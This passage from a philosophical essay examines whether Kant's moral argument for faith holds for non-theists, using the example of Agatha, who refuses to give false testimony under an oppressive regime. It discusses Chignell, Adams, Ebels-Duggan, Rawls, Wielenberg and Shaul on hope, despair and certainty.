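Chignell concedes that a few moral saints may keep their resolve to do their duty even if they see the universe as purposeless matter. Others, whom Chignell calls moral pillars, may keep theirs by believing, as Fichte did, in a moral order with no personal ruler. Chignell thinks that both kinds are rare and that Kant would simply commend them and let them carry on.

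In their joint article, Englert and Chignell disagree about what this concession does to Kant's argument. Kant says that people *must* assume a moral cause of the world, and Englert doubts that a need only most people feel could support that "must". One might reply that all human beings are frail and so need help, but whether despair weakens everyone is an empirical question. Englert also reports Ralf Bader's suggestion that, if resolve is a free choice, it is odd to say that a psychological distraction can hinder it. These worries do not persuade Chignell.

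Englert is right that Kant meant his conclusion to hold for everyone. But a non-theist can accept either interpretation of the need. If it is psychological, it varies from person to person, and Agatha may not have it. If Kant means a need that every rational being has, he must again rely on his claim that duty requires the complete highest good to be possible, which a non-theist already has reasons to reject.

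Observation gives faith some support. Hare describes talking to Eva, a Jewish survivor of the Nazi concentration camps, who said that prisoners who arrived with strong faith and survived left with stronger faith. Her testimony doesn't cover those who died. But Jean Améry, an unbeliever who survived Auschwitz, made a similar observation in *At the Mind's Limits* (1966). He thought that devout prisoners had held up better than sceptical intellectuals like himself, and he said the same of committed Marxists, who expected no help from God. If Améry was right, people in terrible conditions may well need to believe in something beyond themselves, but that something can be a future society.

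### Encouraging other people to be good

Suppose Agatha had asked a friend what to do. Could the friend in good conscience have told her to refuse while believing that refusing would ruin her? *Moral Faith* (Adams, 1995) treats the question of whether morality is good for *other* people as more important than whether it is good for oneself. Morality requires people to care about one another's welfare and to encourage one another to act well. These requirements would conflict if acting well were generally bad for those who did it.

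Adams therefore thinks morality needs faith, by which he means holding to something that a reasonable person might be tempted to doubt. This includes believing that a friend's life is worth living even when she no longer thinks so, and that one person's good doesn't always have to come at another's expense. He doesn't think cynical maxims such as "honesty is the best policy" could replace this faith. They may keep people obeying the rules while the police are watching, but virtue has to survive even when society supports evil.

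People can still revise this kind of faith in light of experience. Someone who once thought that honesty always prospers may come to think that it usually does, which makes her faith more accurate. Adams thinks that giving up moral faith altogether would be different, because a person who wrongly abandons it loses more than one who wrongly keeps it. This argument resembles a wager and is open to some of the same suspicion as Chignell's. Adams replies that in ethics, unlike in chemistry, nobody should expect people who don't care about the answer to be better at finding it. That seems right for whether cruelty is wrong, but less so for whether honest people get promoted, which a careful cynic could find out as well as anyone.

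Adams allows that belief in God or karma may make moral faith easier to keep. But his argument supports only the more modest beliefs, and he leaves open whether they depend on any cosmic order. A non-theist can accept nearly all of this argument. Adams asks only that living morally be *normally* good for people, so Agatha's friend can encourage honesty as a rule. In this case she has to admit that refusing may ruin Agatha, and she can offer to take the children.

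Kyla Ebels-Duggan raises a harder problem for a person with uncompromising duties. As Englert and Chignell report it, nothing guarantees that we will never have to choose between doing something no decent person would do and letting something happen that "no decent person would allow". Agatha faced almost exactly this choice, between slandering a neighbour to save herself and letting her children suffer.

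Agatha could escape the conflict by deciding that only results matter, and sign the statement. Or she could decide that results are not her concern, and avoid doing wrong herself without being troubled by what follows. Ebels-Duggan (2016), in *The Right, the Good, and the Threat of Despair*, recommends hope in God as the best way to avoid both. With this hope, Agatha can refuse to lie and still treat what happens to her children as enormously important, because she entrusts it to God, who can do what she is not permitted to do.

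This describes the attraction of religious hope better than any promise of reward does. A non-theist can also take the outcome seriously by hiding the children, pleading with the official's superiors and grieving if these efforts fail. A surgeon who loses a patient can care about the death without hoping that anyone will undo it. But once Agatha has run out of things to do, a believer in her position could still pray, while a non-theist could only wait.

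### What hope requires

Hope does not require confidence. Chignell distinguishes it from belief, expectation and optimism, and thinks that Kant ended up a hopeful pessimist. In mathematics, someone can hope without even believing that what they hope for is possible. Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Such a claim is necessarily true if it is true at all, so believing that it was possibly true would have committed Goldbach to believing that it was true. He could surely hope that it was true before he believed either.

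Chignell grants this for ordinary hopes. But he thinks that to hope for something she builds her life around, a person must be committed to the view that agents and powers in the actual world could bring it about. That commitment may not be necessary. A mountain rescue team can search for a missing climber for days, at serious risk to themselves, without being sure that anyone could have survived the cold. They need only think that he might have. Agatha needs to think something similar in order to hope for her country.

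Onora O'Neill takes a less demanding view of hope in her lectures "Kant on Reason and Religion" (1996). She argues that people who act on moral principles must hope that such action can make some difference to the world, since otherwise they could not make sense of trying. They need not believe that virtue is guaranteed to bring happiness, or accept any one account of how their efforts could succeed. Some will hope for a life after death and others for progress in history, which Kant also discusses.

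Replacing God with history may change what Kantians hope for less than one would expect. Insole (2015) argues in *Kant on Christianity, Religion, and Politics* that Kant had already made an ideal moral community, rather than God, the thing people hope for. If so, believers and unbelievers can hope for much the same community while disagreeing about who will help bring it about.

John Rawls thought that philosophy could defend a "reasonable faith" in the possibility of a just constitutional government. He meant more than logical possibility. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he describes a decent world order that is better than the present one but within reach of people as they are, and connects it with existing tendencies. If people have good reason to think such an order possible, he says, they can hope that someone will achieve it somewhere, and can do something towards it. He thought that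 this alone, whether or not they succeed, was enough to "banish the dangers of resignation and cynicism".

Rawls has better evidence for his faith than Kant has for his, because reasonably just institutions have existed and historians can study how they arose. But it is still faith in Adams's sense, since a reasonable person might doubt it after reading about the twentieth century. In a later introduction to *Political Liberalism*, Rawls wrote that if no reasonably just society is possible, one might ask with Kant whether it is worthwhile for human beings to live on earth at all.

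Suppose the evidence goes against him and Agatha becomes convinced that the regime will last for centuries. Erik Wielenberg's defence of secular ethics in *Value and Virtue in a Godless Universe* (2005) would still apply. Wielenberg accepts that a world without God may not guarantee justice, but denies that duty depends on such a guarantee. In his view, the fact that something is a duty is itself a reason to do it, and can outweigh self-interest even if nothing ever makes up for the loss. This is essentially the Kantian reply to Sidgwick, without Kant's theology. It gives Agatha a reason to refuse the official even when she has no hope, though it won't do much to help her carry on afterwards.

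### Would certainty be better?

Kant thought that proof of God's justice would turn people into obedient puppets instead of making them better, even if doubt weakens their resolve. He concluded that our minds are "wisely adapted" to our moral task because they cannot know that God exists or that the soul is immortal.

Shaul (2024), in *Kant on the 'Wise Adaptation' of Our Cognitive Faculties*, sets out Kant's reasoning. If people knew that God would reward virtue and punish vice in another life, hope and fear would always be enough to make them obey the moral law. They would never feel duty conflict with their desires, so they would never need to develop the strength of reason that resists desire, and Kant infers that they never would. They would therefore never act from duty, and their actions would have no moral worth. Since they could not then become worthy of happiness, proof of the highest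 good would have made that good impossible.

Commentators disagree about whether this works even on Kant's own assumptions. Eric Watkins objects that Kant thinks people can always act from duty, whatever else they want. Children behave well at first for rewards and later learn to do so for better reasons, and adults who knew about heaven might do the same. Tyler Paytas and Jens Timmermann reply that respect for the moral law awakens only when someone experiences a conflict. They use Kant's example of a man whose ruler threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not be sure he would refuse, but he realises he could.

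Shaul doubts that anyone must go through such a conflict personally. Imagining one might be enough, and Kant recommends telling children stories of this kind for that purpose. Kant also holds that a person can reform his basic character at any time, which makes it hard to see why anyone would first need a particular experience. Shaul leaves open whether the argument succeeds, because the answer depends on unsettled questions about how Kant thinks people develop morally.

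Certainty of reward probably would not always produce obedience. Some smokers are sure that cigarettes are killing them and still smoke, and some people who feel sure of hell still commit adultery. If people can be tempted even when they are certain of the consequences, they still face the conflict in which respect for duty is supposed to develop. Kant's worry works better as a warning about motives than as a proof that ignorance is good for us. A person who is sure that her honesty will be rewarded may find it hard to tell whether she would be honest without the reward.

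Kant's warning about certainty is a problem for anyone who wants faith to steady people's resolve. On his reasoning, the moral danger depends on how certain a person feels, so a believer with no doubts would be in as much danger as one who had proof. Faith has to be strong enough to prevent despair without becoming so strong that it leaves no room for duty. Non-theists run less risk of confusing duty with a bid for reward in another life, but more risk of losing heart.

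### Hope for society and hope for oneself

Rawls hopes that people will achieve a just society someday, somewhere, whereas Agatha wants to be at home with her children while they are still children. A person could be quite confident that a just society will come and still have given up hope of her own release, as many political prisoners presumably have.

How much this matters depends on what threatens her resolve. If she fears that refusing to lie is pointless, hope for a better society may be enough, since her refusal can contribute a little to that society even if she never lives in it. The righteous Spinoza needs more, because he asks for no reward himself but grieves over the fate of the other good people he knows. A just constitution two centuries from now will not help them. Secular hope therefore leaves him with part of his grief, though it gives him a reason to keep working for people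 who are still alive.

If Agatha's trouble is simply that she is unhappy, hope for society addresses it only so far as reform might reach her in time. Kant said in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that all hope is for happiness, and her wish for her own happiness is neither selfish nor a sign that she refused for the wrong reason. A secular Kantian can tell her that she may hope for it as long as it remains possible. The regime might collapse, or a new official might lose her file. This hope depends on her age, her health and the length of her sentence, and her virtue does not make what she hopes for more likely.
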